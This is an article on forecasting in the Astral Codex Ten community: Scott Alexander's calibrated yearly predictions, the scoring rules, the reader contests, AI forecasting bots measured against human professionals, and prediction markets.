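# Forecasting in the Astral Codex Ten community and its predictions about AI

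## Scott Alexander's yearly predictions and how he scored them

Astral Codex Ten is a blog by Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes under his first and middle names. He started it in February 2013 as Slate Star Codex and moved it to the newsletter platform Substack, under its present name, in January 2021. He writes about psychiatry, medicine, politics and artificial intelligence. Many of his readers belong to the rationalist community, a loose network that grew up around the web forum LessWrong. Its members study probability and common errors of judgement, hoping to make fewer of them. The blog's 2022 reader survey had 7,341 respondents, according to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023), an audio edition of the posts.

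Astral Codex Ten readers like to put numbers on their beliefs about the future. Someone who calls a war "a real possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens, but writing down a hundred percentages gives other people a record to check. Such records are also of practical use to Alexander, who wrote in *Mantic Monday*, a post from early 2021, that he likes knowing whose opinions to defer to, how much to defer to them, and where his own biases lie.

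### Calibration and the two scoring rules

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If she calls ten things 80% likely and eight happen, she is calibrated at that level. If only five happen, she is overconfident, and if all ten happen, she is underconfident.

The Brier score and the log score are calculated for each question and then averaged, and lower is better on both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, so the same forecast scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if it rains and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if it doesn't.

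| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |

A Brier score can never be worse than 1, but the log score has no limit, so a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens has an infinitely bad record that no later prediction can repair. A machine-learning scientist who recommended the log score in the comments of Astral Codex Ten guessed that this was why Alexander forbade answers of 0% and 100%. Under both rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. For the Brier score, if she believes the chance is q but writes p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². The slope of that in p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q.

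### The yearly lists

From 2014, Alexander listed statements each year, gave each a probability, and scored them all for calibration after the year ended. Readers commenting on Econlib (2017) counted 59 predictions in 2014 and 99 in 2016. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on the same site, praised the habit as rationality close to "the divine". The 2021 list had 108 items, from the Tokyo Olympics to whether Alexander would be engaged. He blacked out those about private lives and mostly avoided doing research or checking market prices. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* (2021) that his aim was to calibrate his sense of how much he knew, and that expertise on the topics was not part of it.

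To score a list, Alexander throws out predictions that turned out to be ambiguous or that depended on something that never happened. He restates each low-probability prediction as its opposite, so "10% likely" becomes "90% likely not to happen". Then he groups the predictions by probability and counts how many in each group came true.

Alexander scored poorly on his 2020 predictions. Of the statements he put at 50%, 2 of 9 came true, as did 8 of 16 at 60%, 15 of 21 at 70% (on target), 14 of 22 at 80% (nearly four too few), and 16 of 19 at 90%. He also fell short at 95%, though on very few statements. He noted in Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions* that, for the first time, he had been overconfident at every level but one. A year later, in the blog's *Grading My 2021 Predictions*, he reported being slightly underconfident at nearly every level. The table shows both years alongside 2016,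 whose figures come from a reader's copy on Econlib, and totals all three.

| Stated probability | 2016 | 2020 | 2021 | Three years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 of 13 | 2 of 9 | 7 of 13 | 49% |
| 60% | 12 of 21 | 8 of 16 | 11 of 22 | 53% |
| 70% | 13 of 16 | 15 of 21 | 20 of 26 | 76% |
| 80% | 13 of 16 | 14 of 22 | 20 of 23 | 77% |
| 90% | 16 of 17 | 16 of 19 | 10 of 11 | 89% |

Alexander traced most of his 2020 misses to expecting lockdowns to end much sooner than they did and to not foreseeing his dispute with the *New York Times* and its aftermath. One wrong belief can make a dozen predictions fail together, so a hundred predictions provide much less evidence than they would if they were independent. He tentatively suggested that a forecaster who knows strange years happen occasionally, but can't tell when, should look a little underconfident in ordinary years and badly overconfident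 in strange ones. He had been about 4% underconfident in 2019 and about 10% overconfident in 2020, and wondered whether the errors would average out. Over the three years in the table they roughly do, except at 60%, where about half of his predictions came true.

Alexander also judges for himself whether his predictions came true. For 2021 he counted "Google widely allows remote work, no questions asked" as true, but several commenters on Astral Codex Ten objected that Google planned to call people back to the office, citing what its recruiters or managers had told them. He conceded that another prediction, on vaccines and new variants, was ambiguous, and judged it by protection against infection. Misjudging a single prediction he had made with 90% confidence in 2021 would have changed the share that came true at that level by nine percentage points.

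Every year Alexander invites readers to resume a debate about whether the 50% row means anything. One side says it doesn't, because "there will be a Supreme Court appointment" and "there will be no Supreme Court appointment" are the same forecast at 50%. Had he worded all nine of the 2020 statements the other way round, 2 of 9 would have become 7 of 9. The other side answers that people don't choose their wording at random. If the things he writes down at 50% keep failing to happen, he may have a habit of phrasing them in the direction he hopes for, which would be worth knowing. Both arguments are valid, but testing the second would take far more data than he has, because nine fair coin flips produce two or fewer heads about one time in eleven.

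### What calibration leaves out

If it rains in a town on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody learns anything from her. A second forecaster says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the others, and it rains at those rates. His forecasts are useful, but a calibration chart would show both forecasters as perfectly calibrated. The Brier score does distinguish them, because he gets 0.09, which is better than her 0.25.

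A forecaster can also easily be calibrated by accident. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten imagined giving 70% to each of three predictions: aliens won't invade next year, the bottom team in the German football league won't win it, and a bitcoin will cost more than ten million dollars. Two of the three would come true, which is close to 70%, even though all three probabilities are absurd. Another reader replied that this matters only if Alexander is trying to show off, because someone honestly competing with himself has no reason to cheat.

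Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional trader and sports gambler who writes on many of the same subjects, made the fullest case against the method in 2020. He accepts calibration as a sanity check that any serious forecaster has to pass, but argues that people who pick their own questions can pick easy ones, and that anyone can look calibrated at the 75% level by mixing certainties with coin tosses. He prefers to examine the reasoning behind each probability and compare the probability with a market price. Alexander's 2019 list gave Kamala Harris, Bernie Sanders, Joe Biden and Beto O'Rourke a 20% chance each of leading the Democratic field at the end of the year. These were scored as 80% predictions that each candidate would not be leading. If one of the four leads, three of those predictions are right and the 80% level looks fine, although nobody who followed the race thought the four had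 equal chances. The same list gave bitcoin, then at about $3,500, only a 20% chance of passing $5,000. Mowshowitz thought this implied far too narrow a range for such a volatile asset, and the price roughly doubled.

Alexander replied in the comments that many of his numbers come from a feeling, with no explicit model that anyone could test on other cases. He most wants to forecast questions that have no market, such as whether a new virus will become a pandemic or whether he would be happier if he quit his job, and calibration is one of the few checks that work for these. He also doubted that Mowshowitz could judge old forecasts without being influenced by hindsight. Alexander's own number for Biden had been higher than the market's at the time, and he had made money on the difference. His reply seems a good defence of calibration as a private exercise, but it gives an outsider little help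 in deciding whether to trust him over somebody else.

Other people's answers to the same questions give Alexander's scores a point of comparison. When he published a new list, Mowshowitz usually went through it like a trader, buying predictions whose probabilities he thought too low, selling those he thought too high and holding the rest. Astral Codex Ten compared the two of them and a LessWrong user called Bucky on twenty COVID questions from the 2020 list. Alexander used a log score adjusted so that higher was better, answering 50% to everything earned zero and a perfect set of answers earned about 14. Mowshowitz finished barely above zero, and only after a late rule change. Alexander finished below zero and Bucky lower still. All three had given at least 80% to a quick call of the presidential election and about 90% to lockdown ending by November, and a few confident misses like these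 cancelled much of the credit for their correct predictions. The comparison is limited because it covers only twenty questions and Mowshowitz had the advantage of seeing Alexander's answers first.

### Five years at a time

By 2018 Alexander had grown tired of one-year lists because too little changes in a year. For the blog's fifth anniversary he made a set of longer-term predictions, to be graded on 15 February 2023 (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2018). The blogger Bayesian Investor (2018) copied most of them and added their own probability for each, so the two forecasters can be compared on the AI predictions.

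| By February 2023 | Alexander | Bayesian Investor | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person can hail a self-driving car in one US city | 80% | 80% | Yes |
| The same in five of the ten largest cities | 30% | 40% | No |
| Self-driving trucks replace 5% of US truck drivers | 10% | 60% | No |
| Average person can buy a self-driving car for under $100,000 | 30% | 60% | No |
| AI beats a top human at the video game StarCraft | 70% | 70% | Yes |
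| The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, still exists | 80% | 90% | Yes |

Evidence for the first row comes from *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023), in which the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a persistent sceptic about self-driving timetables, covers the paid driverless taxis that ran in part of San Francisco in 2022. The StarCraft prediction came true within a year, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a leading professional. Over the six rows, Alexander's Brier score is 0.06 and his rival's is 0.17, with nearly all of the gap coming from the predictions about trucks and cars. Bayesian Investor conceded this in *5 Year Predictions* (2023). Alexander also predicted correctly, without giving a number, that AI would cause no obvious mass unemployment.

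His political predictions did worse. He gave 70% to some US state approving single-payer health care, and none had a working scheme by 2023. He and his rival both gave 1% to the Supreme Court substantially overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion nationwide, and the Court did so in June 2022. On the log score, that one answer adds a penalty of 4.6, as much as about twenty correct answers at 80% add together.

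When Alexander graded the old list, he made a new one for 2028 with far more predictions about AI. Several of the events he predicted only had to happen once, and already have. He gave a 50% chance to a useful product built on an AI with an internal scratchpad or a stable memory, and in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in hidden notes before it answers. He gave 40% to AI making a short cartoon clip to order, which video generators now do routinely, and 30% to ordinary people being able to get made-to-order deepfake pornography, which is now possible. His 33% prediction that 350,000 Americans would talk every week to an AI they consider a romantic companion also seems likely to come true, though he will judge that one himself.

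Those numbers look too low, but a prediction that something will happen by 2028 can only resolve early if it comes true, so the earliest results always favor forecasters who gave higher probabilities. In this case that was the rival, who gave the cartoon clip a 75% chance.

Alexander gave a 20% chance that AI would be a bigger political issue than abortion in 2028 and another 20% that it would be equally big, while Bayesian Investor gave 55% and 25%. In December 2025, Alexander wrote, citing a survey, that he had failed this prediction, but the question remains open. He had also posted it as *In 2028, will AI be at least as big a political issue* on Manifold, a site where people trade on such questions with play money, and the price later stood at 80%. Traders there pointed out that the question asks about 2028 itself, and one argued that people pick AI from a list of issues when they would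 never have named it unprompted.

So do the items that describe how things will stand in 2028, such as whether the critic Gary Marcus can still find everyday questions that the best language models get ridiculously wrong (30%). Other items depend on how a word is interpreted. Alexander gave a 15% chance to a visible bump in some big economic indicator as a "direct effect" of AI, and Bayesian Investor gave 12% or 20%, depending on what "direct" meant. For two items about AI learning unfamiliar computer games, Bayesian Investor gave 40% and 45% chances that nobody would be able to settle the question.

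### From one man's list to a contest

By 2021, some readers were making their own forecasts on Alexander's questions. One LessWrong user, in *Scott Alexander 2021 predictions* (2021), worked from a copy of the list with the probabilities removed, then checked how much seeing everyone else's numbers changed the answers. *Scott Alexander 2021 predictions market prices resolution* (SimonM, 2022) scored Alexander and Mowshowitz against market prices on 19 of the questions. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.20 for Alexander, 0.16 for Mowshowitz and 0.14 for the markets. The post also gave log scores, but a commenter noticed that the formula was wrong, so those are best ignored. Mowshowitz objected that "buy to 60%" had meant at least 60%, and that he had often not looked up the market price. Alexander accepted the result, writing that nobody should be able to beat the market consistently.

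Sam Marks, an amateur statistician, read SimonM's comparison and Mowshowitz's trades and ran a similar small contest among his friends. It went well, and he asked Alexander whether he and Eric Neyman could run one for the whole readership. The invitation appeared at the end of Astral Codex Ten's *Predictions For 2022*. Entrants answered the public questions from Alexander's list, along with others from the news site Vox and the columnist Matt Yglesias. They followed Alexander's rules, which barred them from checking prediction markets and limited research to five minutes per question. Any question they left blank defaulted to Alexander's own prediction. The prize was a free subscription and a mention on the blog.

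In 2017, a commenter on Caplan's Econlib post said she would pay attention once someone ran a controlled study on more than one person. The later contest had no control group, but 508 people entered it and gave probabilities on 71 questions (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2023).

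## How individuals, crowds, markets and AI forecasters did in the reader contests

### The 2022 contest

Sam Marks and Eric Neyman graded the 508 entries with the log score and ranked them by percentile. Answering 50% to every question would have beaten 11% of the entries.

Twelve of the entrants were superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues had picked out for unusually accurate results in earlier tournaments. Astral Codex Ten (2023) reported that the median superforecaster beat 84% of the other participants. A plain average of all 508 people's answers also reached the 84th percentile, and a more elaborate way of combining them scored only one percentile higher. The average of the superforecasters' answers reached the 97th. Prices from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, reached the 99.5th, and only two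 entrants beat them.

Part of the crowd's success comes from averaging, because under both the Brier score and the log score, a crowd's average forecast can never score worse than its members do on average. If one person gives an event 80%, another gives it 40%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. The average of their forecasts, 60%, scores a better 0.16. But the members' average score is easy to beat in a contest where a few people score terribly. Beating five entrants out of six also requires the members' errors to cancel out.

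Marks and Neyman could find market prices for 61 of the 71 questions, so the comparison covers only those. The markets had an unfair advantage, because the five-minute limit on research didn't apply to traders. They were also at a disadvantage, because most of the prices came from Manifold, which was a few months old, and from markets with fewer than ten traders. Marks and Neyman thought the markets did well because people bet only on questions they know something about, while the contest encouraged everyone to answer everything.

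Alexander finished at the 54th percentile. He roughly estimated that Yglesias would have finished at the 46th and the Vox team at the 17th on the questions the contest borrowed from them. LessWrong users did no better than anyone else, which disappointed him. Liberals and older people had better raw scores than conservatives and younger people, but the differences disappeared when Neyman compared percentile ranks, which a few very bad entries can't distort.

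The organisers also had trouble with their resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a question came true. One question asked whether Nancy Pelosi would announce plans to retire. Yglesias had counted it as true, but she had only announced that she would give up the Democratic leadership. After an entrant pointed out this and other errors, Alexander gave prizes to the seven people who made the top five under either reading.

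### Why a prize for first place rewards overconfidence

Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, won the contest. He told Alexander that he had tried to maximize his chance of coming first rather than the accuracy of each answer, since last place was no worse for him than second. He looked for outcomes that the other entrants were underrating, and thought a Russian invasion of Ukraine was one. An invasion would also push inflation and asset prices away from what most people expected, so he gave more extreme answers on those questions than he would have given to each in isolation. He thought his predictions would have been much worse than the average entrant's if Russia hadn't invaded.

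Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, used a pseudonym several sentences long to explain that he was being overconfident on purpose. According to the entry form, people couldn't gain by giving anything but their honest predictions. He called this "totally false" for anyone who cared only about finishing near the top.

He was right, because honesty gives the best expected score but not always the best chance of winning. If an entrant believes that an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.61, where lower is better. If she says 95% instead, it is 0.93. But when the event happens, the exaggerated answer scores 0.05 and the honest one 0.36. If she says 95% on ten independent questions like this, she beats an honest rival with the same beliefs only if at least nine of the events happen, which has about a 15% chance. That gamble would be foolish for someone advising a government,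 but it can be sensible in a field of 508 where only the first few places earn anything.

A list of winners therefore includes both good forecasters and people who took large risks and got lucky, and one year's results aren't enough to tell them apart.

### The 2023 contest

The next contest had fifty questions and two rounds. In Blind Mode, about 3,300 people answered without seeing anyone else's forecasts, again with at most five minutes per question. Alexander then published all their answers. In Full Mode, 460 people could study those answers, check prediction markets and take as long as they liked. Blind Mode closed on 10 January and Full Mode on 1 February, according to *ACX 2023 prediction contest*, an app that one entrant built to explore the data.

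The table sets the results in Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) beside those of the year before.

| Forecast | Percentile in 2022 | Percentile in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scott Alexander | 54th | 88th |
| Median superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Average of all entrants | 84th | 95th |
| Average of the superforecasters | 97th | Between 95th and 98th |
| Prediction markets | 99.5th | 89th (Manifold only) |
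| Samotsvety | – | 98th |
| Metaculus | – | 99.5th |

Samotsvety is a team of forecasters who usually do well in competitions. Its result should be treated with some caution because one member did the work and the others merely raised no objection. The team also submitted its numbers late for legal reasons, and Alexander took its word that they dated from January. Metaculus is a forecasting site where users state probabilities instead of trading. The site combines these probabilities with a formula that gives more weight to people with good records.

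Five of the 15 top scorers in the 2022 contest entered again, and they averaged the 88th percentile. They should have averaged about the 50th if their first success had been all luck, and stayed in the top 3% if it had been all skill. Alexander concluded that most winners are at about the 90th percentile in skill and owe the rest of their success to luck. The estimate seems reasonable, though the sample is small and the people who came back may have been the keenest.

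Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, came seventh in 2022 and beat all but four people across both rounds in 2023. He started from Manifold's prices and the answers of superforecasters who had given plausible chances for shares and bitcoin to rise. He then adjusted the result by his own judgement, moving more than 15 percentage points away from it on six questions. Douglas Campbell, the economist who got the highest score, said he "mostly didn't research anything too much". Alexander had more confidence in Karger's ability to repeat his success than in Campbell's.

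It is harder to explain why Manifold's prices did worse in 2023 than the median answer of 150 entrants picked at random, since its average question had about 150 traders, up from a handful the year before. Alexander wondered whether trading was making the forecasts worse and suggested that someone double-check. A Manifold user blamed the site's small size at the start of 2023, but it had been even smaller in 2022.

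Some of the drop probably has nothing to do with markets. The median superforecaster also fell, from the 84th percentile to the 70th, so skill seems to have helped less in 2023. Bitcoin began the year at about $16,500 and ended it at $43,000. Good forecasters had been more likely than bad ones to expect a rise, but less likely to expect it to pass $30,000, and they lost points when it did. With only fifty questions, surprises like this can change a percentile a lot. Marks and Neyman's explanation for 2022 may also have stopped applying, because once Manifold had opened a market on every contest question, the traders may no longer have been a few people with special knowledge. None of this explains why Metaculus did so well on the same questions. Alexander's main conclusion was that it had beaten the markets, the superforecasters and the crowd.

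### Metaculus takes over

Alexander invited Metaculus to run the contest from 2024. Metaculus ranked people by the forecasts they held on 21 January and offered $2,500 in prizes. A year later, the 2024 winners were still unannounced. In *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest*, Alexander wrote only that there were "some complications" and that Metaculus had asked him to wait. He had also hoped to show that Metaculus usually beats Polymarket, a large real-money prediction market, but never got around to arranging a fair test.

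The 2025 contest had a $10,000 prize fund, and Alexander was most excited about its bots, AI systems that enter forecasts by themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026) announced that Peter Wildeford came first of 2,975 participants. He had been 20th in 2022 and 12th in Full Mode in 2023, so luck is a poor explanation for his win. The best bot, GreeneiBot2, came ninth, and another called metac-o1+asknews came 11th. The second result may be more telling because that bot is simple. Its name marks it as one of Metaculus's own bots, which Metaculus says search the news, put the question to a standard model with about thirty lines of instructions, do this five times and combine the answers.

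The crowd did well again in 2025. *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, a post on the blog Entropic Thoughts, compares the blogger's forecasts on 32 yes-or-no questions with the combined forecast of all users. The blogger had a Brier score of 0.21, while the combined forecast scored 0.17 (lower is better) and was closer to the truth on 19 of the questions. The blogger finished 218th of 4,557 on the site's leaderboard, which lists more people than the contest's own ranking.

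Readers wrote all the questions for the 2026 contest, and Metaculus paid $700 for the best one. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* explains that entrants had until 17 January to submit forecasts and that later changes count only towards Metaculus's leaderboards. Bots may enter, and the prize fund is again $10,000. There will be no final ranking until the year's questions resolve.

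### AI forecasters in 2026

An AI forecaster is usually a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, inside a program called a scaffold. The scaffold guides the model through a long research process and provides advice, search tools and helper agents. Alexander asked one from the startup FutureSearch whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave a 7% chance. A rival system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is encouraging, but nobody can check the forecasts against the outcome until 2040.

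In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Alexander estimated how far AI forecasters were behind the best human forecasters. Metaculus scores ordinary models and its professional forecasters (Pros) on a common scale, and the models had been gaining about 0.9 points a month. Metaculus had also found that a good scaffold improved scores by about as much as nine months of progress. Alexander extended the trend to July, added nine months for the scaffold, and estimated that the best AI forecasters were at about 31 points, compared with 36 for the Pros. At 0.9 points a month, they would close the gap in about six months.

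About eight of those 31 points come from the allowance for scaffolds, which was based on a finding about nine months old. People in the field told Alexander that the allowance was too low, and if they were right, the best systems had already nearly caught up.

Metaculus tests this more directly by setting a team of ten Pros against a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. It picks the bots by their results on other questions and hides the Pros' forecasts from them. To score the bots on a yes-or-no question, Metaculus divides the probability they gave the actual outcome by the probability the Pros gave it, then multiplies the natural logarithm of that ratio by 100. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did, and a score of −1 means about 1% lower. The last two rows come from *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly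 Gone* (Wilson, 2026) and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the summer one would occur by chance about 94% of the time. Individual bots are further behind the Pros. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer.

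Adding more bots to the team makes it worse, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. But averaging the forecasts of thousands of amateurs worked well in the reader contests. One likely reason for the difference is that bots resemble one another. Nine of the ten best-placed bot makers who answered a spring survey used the same OpenAI model, and bots built on the same model probably make many of the same mistakes.

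People and bots also compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament of about fifty questions. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026 and a Preseen bot came third, which Alexander called a statistical dead heat. Early in the summer Cup, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that on 20 August, eight days before Metaculus (2026) opened the autumn Cup, a bot was leading by 661 points to 621 and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, but a year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. He compares the Cups to exhibition matches and says they don't prove that bots are equal to human forecasters.

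Some founders say their systems already make a lot of money. One told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a real-money prediction market. Another said his was beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but he doesn't think such profits show that bots forecast better than the best people, because a bot can search hundreds of markets a week for badly priced bets, which no person has time to do. The first founder told him he couldn't repeat the feat because his AI had already taken the easy money.

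### The dispute over ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. A perfect forecaster would score 100 on its index, and one who always said 50% would score 50. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports that the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and an ordinary person 62.8. Harford notes that someone would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't.

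The AI systems are now answering different questions from the ones the superforecasters answered in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it adjusts for difficulty with a statistical extrapolation "that grows less reliable over time". It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has a commercial interest in the answer, thinks the flaws are more serious. The 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although earlier experiments had found that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) also raises the possibility of copying. On some questions ForecastBench shows the AI the current market price, and the answers of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those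 prices. A system that repeats the market price will look as good as the market without using any judgement. Both objections are sound, but copying doesn't explain the results on ForecastBench's other questions, which come from economic and similar data series. The age of the human forecasts also doesn't affect Metaculus's contests, where the Pros answer the same questions in the same week as the bots.

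By November Alexander (2026) was making a stronger claim than in July, writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The Metaculus results support "equal", while the evidence for "beat" so far comes from tournament placings. He added that nobody yet knows how well these systems handle conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that they did significantly worse on such questions. To test whether AI systems can predict the effects of a decision, the institute's researchers are using *Freeciv*, a strategy game that lets them reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

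### Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two critics of the idea that superintelligent AI is near, have predicted that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams of people with simple automated tools. They think politics depends so much on chance that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy, so greater intelligence would add little. In chess, by contrast, human players fall far short of the best possible play.

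Alexander usually disagrees with the pair, but he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he had thought about this prediction longer than any of their others without decisively refuting it. If AI forecasters reach the level of the best people and then stop improving, he would take seriously the idea that other skills, such as persuasion and research, also have a ceiling near the human level. If they keep improving, he would expect AI to keep improving at those skills too. He thought the answer would be fairly clear in a year and settled in two.

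The results so far fit both views. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect two seasons of scores close to zero if the bots had reached a ceiling, but a steadily improving team would also score close to zero as it drew level. If Alexander's trend continues, the bots should be clearly ahead by the middle of 2027.

Metaculus's contest is close to the right test, since its Pros can see and discuss one another's forecasts. But it mixes geopolitics with sports, company results and petrol prices, and the spring result came from only 99 questions, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points either way. Metaculus would need more than 300 questions, all geopolitical, to detect a two-point lead. Kapoor and Narayanan would also have to say how large a lead counts as meaningful.

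## Prediction markets and bets on AI milestones

In 2021 Alexander started *Mantic Monday*, a regular column on forecasting, hoping that big, legal prediction markets on important subjects would one day exist. His *ACX Grants Results*, dated 28 December 2021, announced $20,000 for James Grugett, Stephen Grugett and Austin Chen to build a market where anyone could write a question, however subjective, and decide the outcome with no appeal. Alexander had "no idea how this would play out", since a question writer could build up a good reputation and then cheat. Their play-money trial site became Manifold. Three smaller forecasting projects shared another $20,000.

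### Accurate and canonical

A share in a prediction market typically pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 20 cents implies a 20% chance. In Astral Codex Ten's December 2022 *Prediction Market FAQ*, Alexander argued that these prices should be at least as accurate as any expert. Suppose the election forecaster Nate Silver gives the Democrats a 90% chance and the market price is 30 cents. Anyone who trusts Silver can buy shares and expect to triple their money on average. Their buying raises the price, and the opportunity lasts until the price reaches 90 cents.

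Alexander also argued that markets are "canonical", meaning that people who distrust one another's experts can still accept one number. If a Republican site sold shares in a Democratic win for 10 cents, and a Democratic site sold shares in a Republican win for 10 cents, a trader could buy both for 20 cents and collect $1 whoever won. Trades like this pull the two sites towards the same price and make manipulation expensive. Alexander spent $200 of play money to push a market's probability that Austin Chen would be charged with a felony from 5% to 95%, and other traders pushed it back to 5% within an hour.

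Both arguments assume that the profit is worth collecting. On Futuur, a small site, the price implied a 25% chance that humans would reach Mars by 2024, but Alexander would have had to tie up his money for a year to earn about $33 from correcting that price. Questions about AI in 2050 have the same problem, because a trader can earn more by owning stocks in the meantime, and nobody can collect winnings after human extinction. For such questions, Alexander preferred forecasting tournaments or asking people with good forecasting records.

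By July 2026 he thought the first argument was becoming redundant. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that people will be able to get accurate forecasts more easily from an AI than from a market. But if one AI predicts that J. D. Vance would be a great president and another predicts that he would be a bad one, perhaps because a company or government has biased one of them, he argued that people still need a way to choose between them. A market would show which AI makes money, and its price would combine their forecasts. Hundreds of AI agents could also trade on questions too obscure to attract human experts.

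I find the second argument weaker than the first, because profit can force two prices together but can't force anyone to believe them.

Alexander, for example, got estimates of 1% and 2.2% from two AI forecasters for the chance of a treaty in which the United States and China slow down AI and verify the slowdown cryptographically. His allies were spending heavily on this goal. He decided that AI forecasters are not good at this kind of question. He may be right, but a partisan could dismiss any unwelcome market price for the same reason.

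### The 2026 boom

By January 2026, traders were betting billions of dollars a month on prediction markets, up from millions, and sport made up 81% of Kalshi's monthly volume. Alexander had predicted in the FAQ that legal markets wouldn't make gambling much worse. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten that insofar as his advocacy had helped bring this about, "I am bad". He hadn't thought it plausible that a US administration would keep the usual limits on sports betting but let prediction markets ignore them.

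He still trusted the prices on major political events, but he didn't "feel revolutionized". One reason he suggested is that the markets cover the wrong questions. He wanted to know whether AI will be misaligned and whether selling chips to China will help it win the AI race, but questions like these take years to settle, depend on a decision or are hard to judge.

Asterisk (2026) published a count by the head of FutureSearch, whose AI forecasts compete with the markets. He judged 6,797 of about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket to be potentially useful to anyone other than the bettors. A few dozen AI markets had attracted $25 million, but he thought they were too poor to guide a decision. Some were bets on which model would be best that week, as measured by public votes. Heavier trading was associated with better accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, as Alexander's theory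 predicts, but he found no clear relationship in shorter ones.

Large bets can also give people a reason to tamper with the result. One Polymarket question, on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, depended on a think tank's map. Hours before the deadline, the map was changed to show a capture that hadn't happened, and Polymarket paid the people who had bet on it. Alexander considers such cases rare among the thousands of markets that settle each month. A reader of Astral Codex Ten worried that larger sums could tempt officials to change policy. According to the FAQ, insider trading could make prices more accurate, because insiders know more, or less accurate, because it scares other traders away. By January 2026, Alexander thought it should only make them more accurate.

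### Why conditional markets can mislead

A conditional market is supposed to help people make a decision. For example, traders could bet on economic growth if the Democrats win and, separately, on growth if the Republicans win, and they would get their money back in the losing party's market. Voters could compare the two prices before the election, but the difference isn't necessarily the effect of electing one party rather than the other.

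Alexander illustrated this in January 2026 with an invented country that might strike oil before an election.

| | Chance | Growth under Democrats | Growth under Republicans | Chance of a Republican win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oil | 75% | 5% | 2% | 50% |
| Oil | 25% | 10% | 7% | 90% |

The Democrats add three points of growth whether or not there is oil. But oil helps the Republicans win, so a Republican victory is a sign of oil. The chance of oil is 37.5% if the Republicans win and 6.25% if they lose. Accurate prices would therefore imply growth of about 3.9% under the Republicans and 5.3% under the Democrats, a gap of only 1.4 points. If oil added ten points of growth instead of five, prices would imply slightly higher growth under the Republicans, even though their effect on growth would still be three points worse with or without oil.

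To fix this, he proposes a second pair of markets, where traders bet on the first pair's prices the day before the election. By then everyone will know about the oil. Today's forecasts of those prices would average 3.25% and 6.25%, which gives the correct gap of three percentage points. The method still fails if voters are reacting to something that traders haven't yet noticed. In July he suggested asking an AI forecaster the causal question directly, and FutureSearch added that option after reading his draft. However, nobody can check the answer, because only one party will govern.

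### The image bet

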